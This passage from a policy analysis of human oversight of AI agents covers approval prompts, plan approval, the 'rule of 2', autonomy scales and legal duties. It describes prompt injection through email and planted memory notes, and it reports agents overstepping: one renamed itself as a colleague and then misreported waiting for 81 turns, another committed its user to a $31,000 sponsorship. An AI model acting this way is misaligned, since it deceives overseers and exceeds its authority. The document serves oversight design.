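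Suppose one 100-step task in 20 goes off course and contains ten harmful steps, while the other 19 contain none. The average is still one harmful step in 200, but without review only 5% of tasks do any harm, compared with 39% in the earlier case. Review prevents fewer of the bad outcomes here. A reviewer who catches 89% of harmful steps will catch all ten only 31% of the time, so about 3.4% of tasks still do some harm.

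If she catches one, refuses that command and carries on, she still faces the other nine, but she may prevent most of them by stopping the task and finding out what went wrong. Even a reviewer with the testers' 13.6% catch rate has a 77% chance of noticing at least one of the ten, though often only after several have gone through.

A reviewer's lapses of attention can also cluster. She might catch every harmful step in 89% of her sessions and approve everything in the rest. If the assistant's errors are independent, the average chance of harm in a 100-step session is then about 4.3%, slightly lower than if her lapses were scattered at random. But the chance is 39% in a session when she isn't paying attention, and her average catch rate doesn't show that. The problem is worse if she misses a particular kind of danger because she doesn't understand it. If the assistant mostly makes mistakes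 of that kind, her review gives almost no protection, however high her average catch rate is.

### When no single step looks wrong

Suppose an office has €2,000 a month for supplies, and an employee approves each order her AI purchasing assistant proposes. She generally accepts anything under €500 that the office can use. In one month the assistant proposes twelve orders of €450 each, for items such as toner, chairs and a label printer. She reads every request properly and approves all twelve, so the office spends €5,400.

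This is easy to fix once someone has thought of it, because the approval prompt can show the month's total. Leaks of private information are harder to fix. Say an assistant is arranging a meeting with a client and reads the staff absence records to see who is free, which is sensible. Fifteen steps later, it drafts a polite email explaining that Marta can't come because she is recovering from surgery. The reviewer might assume that Marta had told the client herself. The email is a problem because of where the information came from, and the prompt doesn't show that.

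The Spanish data protection regulator, the AEPD, describes a slower version, in which an attacker asks an agent a series of innocent-looking questions. One answer might reveal that the finance director is away until the 14th, another that her deputy approves payments in her absence, and a third that the deputy started last week. Each answer seems harmless, but from all three a fraudster can work out whom to impersonate, when, and who is likely to fall for it.

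Mistakes can build up in a similar way without an attacker. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how an agent reuses early results as though they were correct, so a missing filter or a wrong ID can distort everything that follows and still leave the output consistent. If the purchasing assistant reads last year's staff list and counts 60 people instead of 40, its orders for desks, chairs and screens will all match, and the reviewer may take that as a reason for confidence.

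*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a stranger example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

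Wang and colleagues say the damage came from how these steps connected. That's true of the waiting, which looks reasonable at any one turn. But a person asked to approve the renaming would have had a good chance of stopping it, since the task didn't call for it. Per-step review can work well when one action in a chain of errors is obviously odd, but it is much weaker when every action is ordinary, as with the twelve orders.

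### Approvals that close off other choices

Early approvals also limit the options at later steps, so a later approval may show only that the user prefers that step to the alternatives left. Suppose a travel assistant proposes a non-refundable flight for €180, the cheapest available, and the user accepts. The flight lands after the last train, so the assistant proposes a taxi for €140. The user approves this too, because the alternative is a night at the airport. An afternoon flight for €260 and a €15 train would have cost €45 less, but it's too late to choose them when the assistant proposes the taxi.

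Both approvals were reasonable when the user gave them. She compared the flight with other flights and the taxi with being stranded, but never compared the two complete journeys. The same thing happens in software, where a user might approve an assistant's choice of database at step 10 and discover at step 80 that it can't do something she needs. She can refuse step 80, but she would have to undo 70 steps to choose a different database.

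To notice these problems, a reviewer has to remember much more than the current prompt shows. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that effective approval requires judging each decision as an expert in the task, anticipating unintended outcomes, and keeping track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions. They argue that current interfaces aren't designed to support this much memory and attention. Theirs is a position paper, and it doesn't measure how often reviewers fail for this reason.

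Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original fault typically entered about 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was another 67% of the run. In a 100-step task, that would put the fault around step 18 and the visible failure around step 85, so a reviewer may need to look back about 67 steps to find the cause.

In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A person with the whole record and enough time might have done better, but an approval prompt usually shows the next action, and the evidence may be forty steps back. These figures should be read with some caution because an AI model (Claude) did the annotation. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often long tasks go wrong.

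### Less human involvement in harder tasks

In Anthropic's data on its business customers, people were involved in 87% of actions on simple tasks but 67% on complex ones, where there are more connections to keep track of. Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence, may also bring harder tasks. Anthropic couldn't test the second explanation because the data doesn't include users' experience levels. The first explanation seems very likely to account for at least part of the gap. If the percentages applied within each task, a simple ten-step task would include about one action with no human involvement, and a complex 300-step task would include about 99.

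The assistant partly makes up for this by asking questions. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Because the assistant has a record of the earlier steps, its questions can help reveal consequences that a single approval prompt doesn't show. But it can only ask about problems it has recognised. If it has counted 60 staff from the wrong list without noticing, it has no particular reason to ask.

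Anthropic also found that only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is less reassuring for long tasks. If irreversible actions occurred at random, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably don't occur at random, but Anthropic couldn't check because it had to analyse actions without being able to reconstruct the sequences they belonged to. The 0.8% figure also doesn't measure how often several reversible actions add up to something that is hard to undo.

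### The "rule of 2"

One way to deal with dangerous combinations is to rule them out before the task begins. The AEPD recommends a "rule of 2", which concerns three things an agent might be able to do:

- process information that nobody has checked, such as incoming email;
- get access to sensitive information;
- act automatically, for example by sending a message or changing a record.

The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email. A stranger could send it a message with hidden instructions to collect private documents and forward them, an attack known as prompt injection. Reading the message, opening the documents and sending a reply are all ordinary things for an email assistant to do, but the attack needs all three. An agent may therefore have any two of these abilities, but it should not have all three without human supervision.

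The organisation can break the chain wherever doing so is least disruptive. If the agent must read strangers' emails and private files, a person should check whatever it sends. If it must read private files and send replies automatically, it should accept only information the organisation has good reason to trust. If it must read strangers' emails and reply automatically, it should have no access to private information.

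Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapted the idea for AI agents from a similar security rule for browser code, set by the developers of Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Meta applies the limit to a session, meaning one continuous run that starts with a clean record. An agent can sometimes change its abilities during a session. For instance, it might search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate with the outside before it opens internal systems. If it opened the internal systems first, it could read the files there and then leak them on the instructions of a malicious web page.

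Unlike per-step review, the rule doesn't rely on anyone noticing that an email at step 19 contains something from a file opened at step 4. But it has gaps, because an agent with long-term memory can carry information between sessions. The AEPD warns that attackers can plant instructions in that memory which take effect later. If Monday's session reads the web and saves a note, and Tuesday's session reads the note along with client files, the note has to count as unchecked information. Otherwise the attack could succeed even though both sessions complied with the rule.

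Agents that need all three abilities still need human review, with its usual problems. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. If only outgoing messages need approval, the reviewer has less to read, but she still has to recognise private information in them.

The rule also doesn't cover most ordinary mistakes, as Meta says explicitly. The office's purchasing assistant could buy from one trusted supplier, have no access to private data, and comply fully while spending €5,400. To prevent that, somebody has to set a separate limit on the total. The AEPD treats its rule as a minimum for security and a starting point for a fuller assessment.

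### Approving the plan instead

Plan approval lets a person judge the steps together before any of them happens. Anthropic says it introduced the option in Claude Code because people tune out repeated prompts and most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. Users reject a far larger share of plans than of single prompts, which fits that explanation.

A plan makes some of the earlier problems easy to see. One page shows that the twelve orders come to €5,400, and a travel plan shows the late flight next to the taxi. A plan also lets the user correct a bad assumption before the assistant builds on it, which can matter more than being able to go back afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

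But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details the agent later passes to other software. The person might approve "send the revised contract to the client", and the assistant might then attach the version with internal comments. Of the 95 faults that Wang and colleagues traced, 37 arose while the system was setting up the task or choosing what to do, and 34 arose while it was carrying out an action. The rest came mostly from interpreting or checking results. Even perfect review of the plan would probably have missed more than half of these faults.

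Circumstances can also change after approval. Suppose a manager approves a plan to order 40 identical chairs from a named shop for delivery on Friday. When the assistant goes to order them, the shop has only 25. The assistant could order 25, buy the rest elsewhere in a slightly different colour, or wait a week for all 40. Each option departs from the plan, and the manager's approval doesn't show which one she would prefer.

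Anthropic acknowledges that agents often meet things their plans didn't cover. An agent can fill some of these gaps by looking something up, but only the user can settle questions of preference. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions. This helps, but it leaves the agent to decide when the user's approval no longer applies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* uses the term notification, rather than control, for cases where an agent asks only after placing an order that can't be cancelled.

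Users may also trust the plan too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, but an agent can depart from a plan written in ordinary sentences. The payment protocol AP2 is stricter, because the customer's limits go to the shop and the payment company, whose software can reject an order that exceeds them. That works for a price or a date, but it's much harder to write software that checks whether an agent has followed the intent of a plan to "tidy up the customer database".

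Per-step review and plan approval therefore catch different mistakes. A manager could approve the plan for the chairs and still ask to see any order that differs from it. She would then review perhaps two actions instead of forty, and would know what she had agreed to. The weak point is deciding what counts as a difference, particularly if the agent decides.

### Passing work to other agents

Both kinds of approval get harder when an agent hands part of its work to other agents. Anthropic says that when Claude passes tasks to "subagents" working in parallel, the user no longer has a single visible thread of actions to follow. If five subagents ask for approval, the user sees prompts from five different tasks mixed together. If they don't ask, each may make its own plan for its part of the approved plan, and nobody will have read these new plans.

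Limits can get lost in the same way. Suppose the manager approves a budget of €2,000, and the main assistant gives each of three subagents that same limit, one for furniture, one for stationery and one for kitchen supplies. Each subagent keeps within its instructions, but together they spend €6,000. The limit now applies to each part of the work instead of the whole.

An article in Solicitors Journal on agents and the law warns that when one agent passes on an error, later agents may treat it as fact and turn it into an irreversible action before any person has reviewed the whole chain. A human team can make this mistake too, but a colleague who receives an odd figure may ask where it came from. Mitchell and colleagues note that failures between agents can arise when one does not provide information or the other does not ask for it.

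*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action as the chains grow longer and more complex. It gives the job of keeping oversight coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that divides work among the agents. This is sensible because that operator is in the best position to see that three budgets of €2,000 came from a single budget. It's less clear what should happen when the agents belong to different companies and no company operates the whole chain.

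### Can anyone still trace responsibility?

People can learn a lot afterwards from a complete log. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts use the record of the interaction as their main evidence and look for the point where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In one of its cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

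It is fairly easy to see where the agent departed from its task here. Contacting people was part of the task, but promising them $31,000 probably wasn't. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was ever part of a plan shared with the user, or whether the agent chose it without consulting him. Requiring approval for that step would very likely have prevented the trouble, but Heyneman would have had to be awake to review it.

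This approach fits the office's twelve orders less well. If the log records the €2,000 budget, the fifth order can be identified as the one that exceeded it. If nobody told the assistant about the budget, it never left the authorised task. The log would then have an employee's approval beside every order, which could make her look responsible for the whole overspend, even though her employer had asked her to check the orders one at a time and had given her no running total.

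The AEPD warns against blaming supervisors for problems in a system's design or in how an organisation runs it. It says that supervisors need clearly assigned but limited responsibility, and that their role doesn't replace the organisation's own duty of care. AB 316, a California law that Yao discusses, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame among them.

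To explain the email about Marta's surgery, an investigator would need to know which file the information came from and how it reached the draft, not only which permissions were given. The AEPD recommends recording the source of data, each change to it and each place it goes. Running the task again may not help, since a small difference in timing or wording can lead an agent to take different steps. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers of high-risk agents to save enough of the system's state to replay a chain of actions.

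Even with a detailed log, people can misjudge who or what failed. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from a public collection, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the human labelers blamed one of the other agents. They may have been right about an earlier mistake, but their labels left out the software that produced the answer.

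An article in Solicitors Journal says organisations should allocate responsibility explicitly in advance, so that courts don't have to piece it together later. The office could do this simply by making one person responsible for the monthly total and giving her the power to stop the assistant when the total gets close to €2,000.

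## What other lines could be drawn?

An employee can stop the office's purchasing assistant when its monthly total reaches €2,000 without deciding whether it is a tool or an agent. She needs to know how much it can spend and when it will ask her. The per-step test covers only when it asks, and allows only two answers. Researchers have proposed several other ways to classify these systems, most of which don't use just two categories. A good replacement would lead different inspectors to the same answer, be hard for companies to game, give the same result when somebody changes a setting, and bear some relation to the harm a system could do. No proposal so far does well on all four criteria.

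### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, borrows from British law on self-driving vehicles to propose a scale that could help lawyers decide who is liable when an AI agent causes harm.

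*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. Its scale, which Spain's and Singapore's regulators both cite, names each level after the user's role. In the paper's example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy, and the model and its software stay the same at every level.

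1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries or completes lines of code, and carries out nothing that the user has not requested or approved.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but asks about the user's preferences. The user can request changes, but may have no way to take over.
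4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off.
5. **Observer.** The agent makes every decision. The user can read the logs and switch it off.

Feng and colleagues class all five levels of their scale as agents. A system is an agent on this scale whether its user approves only consequential actions or every action, so they reject the idea that approval turns an agent into a tool. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent summarise, runs from "tool" to "agent", with "consultant", "collaborator" and "expert" in between.

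The coding assistant that asks before every command is hard to place on the scale. Feng and colleagues say that an agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, which suggests level 1. But at level 1 the user makes the plan, and the coding assistant makes its own, as agents do at levels 3 and 4. The scale combines who plans with who approves, but an agent can make its own plan and still need the user's approval for each step.

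The levels also don't correspond very closely to potential harm. Feng and colleagues consider a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself about as risky as a level 4 agent that can do so only after its user gives a simple approval. If the user approves by habit, the level 4 agent differs only in needing a click.

To make the levels usable, they propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate for that level. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of software and environment, so a developer who let the agent change a database would have to renew it.

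Certifying a maximum handles changeable settings fairly well. If any user can turn off the approval prompts, the certificate should give the level the assistant reaches without them. An outside tester also makes cheating harder. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), which proposes tiers for robots and AI agents, recommends independent audits to guard against "tier gaming", in which manufacturers understate what they have built to avoid heavier duties.

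The test that Feng and colleagues sketch has a flaw, though. The tester first runs the agent without help and rates it level 5 if it completes enough tasks. If it doesn't, the tester starts answering requests for approval, then gets gradually more involved until the agent succeeds. A coding assistant that asks about every command would stall in the first round but could succeed in the next, where the tester only has to keep approving, so it might be rated level 4. Feng and colleagues would check the log of the tester's involvement before settling the level, but their descriptions of the levels still don't make clear where the assistant belongs.

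### Who approves, and what the action can do

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from "agency", by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy and low agency. One with access to many services that keeps asking its user for feedback is the reverse. (Osmond and Jego use "agency" differently, for the presence of a loop.)

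Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give agency its own five levels. At level 1, a system only works with text it has been given. At level 2 it can use safe local software, and at level 3 it can read outside sources. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments or final submissions.

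They treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. This seems right, since clicking "approve" before a payment doesn't make the money easier to recover. It also keeps half of the classification stable, because turning off the coding assistant's prompts raises its autonomy but doesn't change its agency. Safin and Balta call a system with high agency and low autonomy a "supertool", which is a fair name for an assistant that can file official records but waits for a person to trigger each step.

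The two scales are separate, but Safin and Balta argue that designers have to choose the levels together. The more a system does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so it should have less power to do damage. For example, the system can write to a draft record that a person or another process later makes final, so that a wrong entry does very little harm.

Inspectors may disagree about what is reversible. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. Safin and Balta rate sending these emails as reversible, partly because the recipients can notice mistakes, but Anthropic counted an email to a customer as irreversible in its analysis of agents' actions. If a document with someone's medical history goes to the wrong department, the recipient can report the error but will still have read the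 document.

Even the autonomy levels changed when they were borrowed. Safin and Balta let the observer intervene, while Feng and colleagues give the observer only an off switch. A coding assistant that runs without prompts but lets its user interrupt is therefore probably at level 5 on Safin and Balta's scale and level 4 on Feng and colleagues'. A statute that referred to "level 4 agents" would have to specify which scale it used.

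*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by ExxonMobil staff, proposes a different pair of scales, one for what an agent is able to do and one for what the company allows it to do. The company picks a permitted level, no higher than the agent's capability, at which it finds the risk acceptable. The paper compares this to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask first.

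Zheng and colleagues' middle level of permission can include agents with or without human review of each step. An agent at this level may act if a person approves the action, if the company can reverse it, or if some other safeguard limits the damage. A coding assistant that saves its changes to a version-control system can qualify without approval because developers can restore the old files. An agent that sends commands to a chemical plant can't rely on reversal, so it needs approval or another safeguard. These levels are tied more closely to harm than the per-step test is, but an agent's level depends on the company's own view of acceptable risk. That works for a company managing its own plant, but less well for a regulator who suspects that the company is judging its own risks too leniently.

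### Adding more dimensions

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) combines a threshold with several scales. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps while adapting to circumstances, and keep track of the state of its environment. Bent then rates the system's "agenticness" as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: how it interacts with its environment, how complex its goals are, how well it learns, how consistent it stays over time, and how autonomous it is.

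A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent with intermediate autonomy because it can run by itself, handle simple errors and return to its charger. A basic chatbot doesn't qualify. The stock program probably doesn't either, because its target is fixed.

Bent's autonomy scale mostly measures how well a system copes with the unexpected, so it can rank systems in the opposite order from the per-step test. It gives the lowest rating to an automated trading system that works independently within strict limits, and the middle rating to a personal assistant that still needs its user's confirmation for significant decisions. This makes sense for researchers comparing abilities, but the trading system could lose far more money than the assistant before anyone noticed.

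*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) addresses harm more directly. It rates agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and "efficacy", which combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets the same efficacy score as one with moderate powers exercised through human intermediaries. The same model can be rated very differently depending on the software and environment around it.

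Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into simulated, physical, and "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people. An assistant that pays a supplier online doesn't fit any of these well, since the money is real, nothing physical moves, and no person carries out the payment. The scheme needs another category to cover the most common commercial agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their scores as rough guides that need more work, and suggest reversibility as a possible addition.

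Lassiter and Bent's survey collects ways to measure Bent's five dimensions. One of the measures turns the per-step test into a matter of degree. If H is the number of times a person has to step in during a task, including to approve something, and T is the number of steps, then across a set of tasks

interventions per step = (sum of H) / (sum of T)

Another possible measure is the share of steps for which an assistant asks permission. An assistant that asks before each of 300 steps scores 1, and one that asks only before the single payment scores about 0.003. The measure is easy to calculate from a log, but it counts the payment the same as opening a file. An assistant could also raise its score by asking permission for trivial things.

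### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues would avoid some arguments about behaviour by scoring how developers have built a system. They give one of three ratings to each of five things: the consultation setting described earlier, whether the system can run any code or only certain prepared operations, whether a container separates it from the machine it runs on, whether its agents' exchanges have a fixed end, and whether users can see what it is doing.

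GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications rated, shows why the extra ratings help. It always consults its user, so the per-step test would apparently make it a tool. But it gets the highest autonomy rating for being able to run arbitrary code, for having access to both the internet and the local machine, and for setting no end to its agents' exchanges. Checking only for human input would miss most of what makes it risky.

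The method requires few resources, and inspectors can use it before anyone runs the system. It also shows the importance of defaults, which most developers in the sample kept. But downstream developers can add their own software, which partly explains why the raters agreed so little about what actions each application could take. Feng and colleagues also object that code doesn't show how people and agents interact in use. The ratings also measure the range of possible actions better than their consequences. A system that can only pay one particular supplier would get a lower rating for its actions than one that can run any code in a sealed test environment, although the sealed environment would lower the second system's rating elsewhere.

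### Delegated authority

The line could also depend on what a person has authorised the system to spend, change or commit them to. Bent cites a 2024 proposal by Whitt to measure "agentiality", or how far a system is actually authorised to represent its user. Shajari (2026) gives a more detailed version in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. The person or organisation sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. The agent's current authority falls within that ceiling and covers which actions it may take, on what resources, up to what limits, and with whose approval. Software blocks any consequential action outside the current authority.

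Shajari writes A ⪯ B if authority A is no more permissive than authority B in any respect. Often, each of two authorities is more permissive than the other in some respect. Suppose one assistant is allowed to spend €500 but not to see customer records, and another is allowed to read the records but not to spend anything. A single scale would have to rank one above the other, which would hide the fact that each has a permission the other lacks. Listing each assistant's permissions avoids this.

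An agent's authority can also shrink while its software stays the same. In Shajari's example, a trading agent places an approved order in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit, so the order must be authorised again. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker, but the same check could help when circumstances change after a person approves a plan.

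The line could also be drawn by delegated authority, so that a system is an agent to the extent that it can spend money, change records or make commitments for its user without a further human decision. This resembles the narrower version of the per-step test suggested earlier, but it also measures how much authority the system has. Approving the purchasing assistant's plan gives it authority to spend up to the limit, and clicking "don't ask again" gives the coding assistant standing authority to run the tests.

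The main danger is that an agent may be able to do more than its company says it is allowed to do. A company might say that its assistant can spend only €500 while giving it a card with a €10,000 limit, and an inspector should go by the card's limit. An agent's promises are harder to control than its spending. The agent that agreed to the Davos sponsorship did so in messages, so a limit on payments alone wouldn't have stopped it.

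### The five cases again

The scales don't all settle these cases, so some placements below are judgements. "Outside" means the scheme covers only systems with an AI model.

| Case | Feng and colleagues | Safin and Balta | Bent | Cihon and colleagues | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email chatbot | Level 1 | Autonomy 1, agency 1 | Not an agent | No actions | None |
| Coding assistant, approval on | Level 1 by approval, 3 or 4 by planning | Autonomy 1 to 4, agency up to 5 | Agent | Can run any code, always consults the user | Only what it may do without asking |
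| Coding assistant, approval off | Level 4 if the user can still step in | Autonomy 5, agency up to 5 | Agent | Can run any code, never consults the user | Whatever its account and sandbox allow |
| Purchasing assistant, plan approved once | Level 3 or 4 | Autonomy 3 while planning and 5 while buying, agency 5 | Agent | Prepared operations, no consultation while buying | Spending up to the approved limit |
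| Stock program without AI | Outside | Outside | Probably not an agent | Outside | Ordering paper under a fixed rule |

Bent's threshold is the most stable for the coding assistant, which counts as an agent whether the prompts are on or off. But it doesn't distinguish an assistant that waits for approval before deleting a database from one that doesn't. Safin and Balta's pair of scales does, and also separates both from the chatbot. Delegated authority is the only approach here that is useful for the stock program, which could waste money on paper but can't do much else. Classification by delegated authority also changes when somebody changes a setting, but that seems right here because the possible harm changes too.

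### Are scales too hard to enforce?

A defender of the per-step test can reply that regulators need a rule they can apply, and that an inspector only has to check whether a system waits for a person. A five-level scale has four boundaries to argue over, two such scales make 25 combinations, and Bent's five dimensions with three ratings each make 243. Companies also have a reason to stay just below whichever level brings new duties, which is the safe harbour that Osmond and Jego complain about.

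Bent acknowledges that new definitions are hard to enforce. The response is aimed mainly at researchers, who can adopt the framework if they find it useful, and it won't persuade a company that benefits from vague definitions.

A law doesn't have to use every boundary in a scale with several levels. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives each of its levels a checkable criterion. At level 2, the system recommends actions from a fixed list and logs every recommendation, and a person decides whether to carry them out. At level 3, the system carries out actions of low or moderate importance by itself. The boundary between these levels is very close to the per-step test, so a regulator could use this boundary and keep the others for more dangerous systems.

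Companies also gain more by avoiding a single line than they would if duties increased in stages. If every duty starts when approval stops, a company can avoid all of them by adding one approval prompt. The per-step test is also less simple than it looks, since a workable version already needs rules about standing permissions, locked settings and the size of a step.

Still, the objection is a good reason to avoid Bent's full set of dimensions in a statute, and perhaps to avoid numbered levels where a plain description would do. Some limits on delegated authority are easy to enforce. For example, a payment company can refuse an order above €2,000 without knowing how the assistant works or whether anyone is watching it. Limits on what an assistant may promise or disclose are harder to enforce, because a person or other software has to read what it sends.

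## What oversight duties should follow from each definition?

The legal definition of an AI agent matters mainly because it determines who has to take precautions such as setting a spending limit. A payment company can refuse an assistant's order above €2,000 whatever the law calls the assistant, but only if someone has set that limit. A legislature could define an agent by the absence of real review, by the ability to act without review, by access to consequential actions, or by level of autonomy. Each definition suits some duties better than others, and each leaves companies a different way to avoid them.

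| Duty | What would satisfy it | Who is best placed to carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of actions | A log that the surrounding software writes and the model cannot edit | Provider builds it, deployer keeps it |
| Limits on authority | Caps and permissions that ordinary software enforces | Deployer sets them, provider makes them possible |
| A working means to stop | A control that cancels queued work and withdraws the system's access | Provider builds it, deployer tests and staffs it |
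| Approval of irreversible or costly actions | A person sees the likely effects before the action | Provider designs the prompt, deployer sets the threshold |
| Trained reviewers | People with enough knowledge, authority and time | Deployer |
| Planted-error tests | Harmless fake proposals mixed in with real ones | Deployer, with an outside auditor choosing the errors |
| Incident reports | Prompt reports of serious harm, including harm from steps a person approved | Deployer and provider |

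Users are missing from the last column because an employee usually has no say over logs, limits or staffing. It seems fair to expect her to read what a well-designed prompt shows her and to report problems, but not much more. A private customer has no employer to carry the deployer's duties, so the provider has to take on more of them.

The records should not depend on the agent's own account of what it did. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that such accounts are unreliable explanations made up afterwards, and that regulators should accept only records that the infrastructure captured at the time.

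### If an agent is a system nobody really reviews

If the law treats a system as an agent whenever nobody examines each step in practice, the deployer must bear most of the duties, because the provider can't see whether a customer's staff are reading the approval prompts. The provider can still make review possible by showing the effects of each action and letting customers insert test prompts.

Two sets of duties should follow from this definition. A firm that admits nobody reviews the steps needs protections that work without a reviewer, such as spending limits, alarms and a way to stop the system. A firm that says its staff do review them, and so claims to be using a tool, should have to prove it by showing that the reviewers are trained, have reasonable workloads and catch errors planted to test them.

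Such a test is fairly easy to run, since an employer can put harmless text in a prompt, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Suppose an auditor plants ten errors in a month's prompts and passes reviewers who catch at least eight. If each catch is independent, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors will pass about 93% of the time, and one who catches 60% will pass about 17% of the time. Someone with the testers' average of 13.6% would almost never pass. The planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, since programmers in an earlier experiment were more careful just after the agent had visibly failed.

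A firm could evade its oversight duties by producing evidence of review without real review. It could keep every prompt on the screen for ten seconds so that the log records ten seconds of apparent attention, or test its reviewers with planted errors that anyone would notice. The auditor should therefore choose the planted errors, and some should be orders that look ordinary individually but together exceed a budget.

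### The approve button

The loophole is much larger if the legal definition depends only on whether the software waits for approval. At five seconds a click, one employee can approve 1,000 steps in 83 minutes. A firm could use such quick approvals to avoid every duty the law places on agents, while making the system hardly any safer.

The button also changes who gets the blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends drugs a patient shouldn't take. The nurse acting as the human in the loop gets blamed for missing the mistake, and the chatbot does not. The paper uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term for such a person, "moral crumple zone", because the nurse absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

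Elish's explanation comes from aviation. Regulators certify the autopilot, but not the way pilots and autopilots work together. If the autopilot did what its certificate required, the pilot seems to be the only part that could have failed. Approval prompts could easily produce the same result. If the law requires only that a prompt appear, and one did, an investigator will find fault only with the person who clicked it. Planted-error tests help because they test the person and the software together.

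A legislature could narrow the loophole by letting human approval of each step replace only the duties it makes unnecessary. A firm with good reviewers might need fewer automatic alarms, but it would still need logs and a way to stop the system. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this for high-risk systems, since adding a reviewer does not generally take a system out of that category.

### If an agent is a system that could act without review

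Under this definition, the coding assistant is an agent even while its user approves every command. The most suitable duties fall on the provider, who decides what the software can do before anyone buys it. These duties could include supplying a reliable log, a stop control, and a setting that lets an administrator prevent users from turning off the approval prompts. Once built, most of these features cost little per customer, which matters because the definition includes many systems that people supervise well.

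If an assistant has passed work to five other assistants and queued thirty orders, the stop control must halt all of them as well as the assistant itself. The safest design probably revokes the assistants' passwords and payment credentials, because that works even if the model keeps going. The deployer should test the control from time to time and decide who may use it.

A provider could escape the oversight duties for agents by selling an assistant that only writes proposals and leaving another company to sell the add-on that carries them out. Neither product can do much harm by itself. A rule would have to cover whoever combines them, and perhaps also a provider who advertises the combination.

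Nannini and colleagues distinguish between the company that provides the model, the company that builds it into an agent, and the organisation that uses the agent. The model company can't lock the approval prompt in another company's product, so calling both companies "the provider" would make it unclear which one has to build the lock.

### If an agent is a system that can do something consequential

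Duties based on consequences start with an inventory. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent provider's first task under EU law is to list all of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the purchasing assistant, the inventory would include reading the stock list, emailing sellers, placing orders and paying. A firm might leave out the emails because they cost nothing to send, but an email accepting a seller's terms can commit the office to pay.

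The firm can then set limits for each action and require approval only for the few that need it. Yao would require confirmation before an action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves a significant amount of money or has legal consequences. Yao notes that today's coding assistants mostly ask for approval of technically risky actions, such as editing files or accessing the network. An assistant could therefore publish an accusation about someone without asking, even if it asks before running a harmless test.

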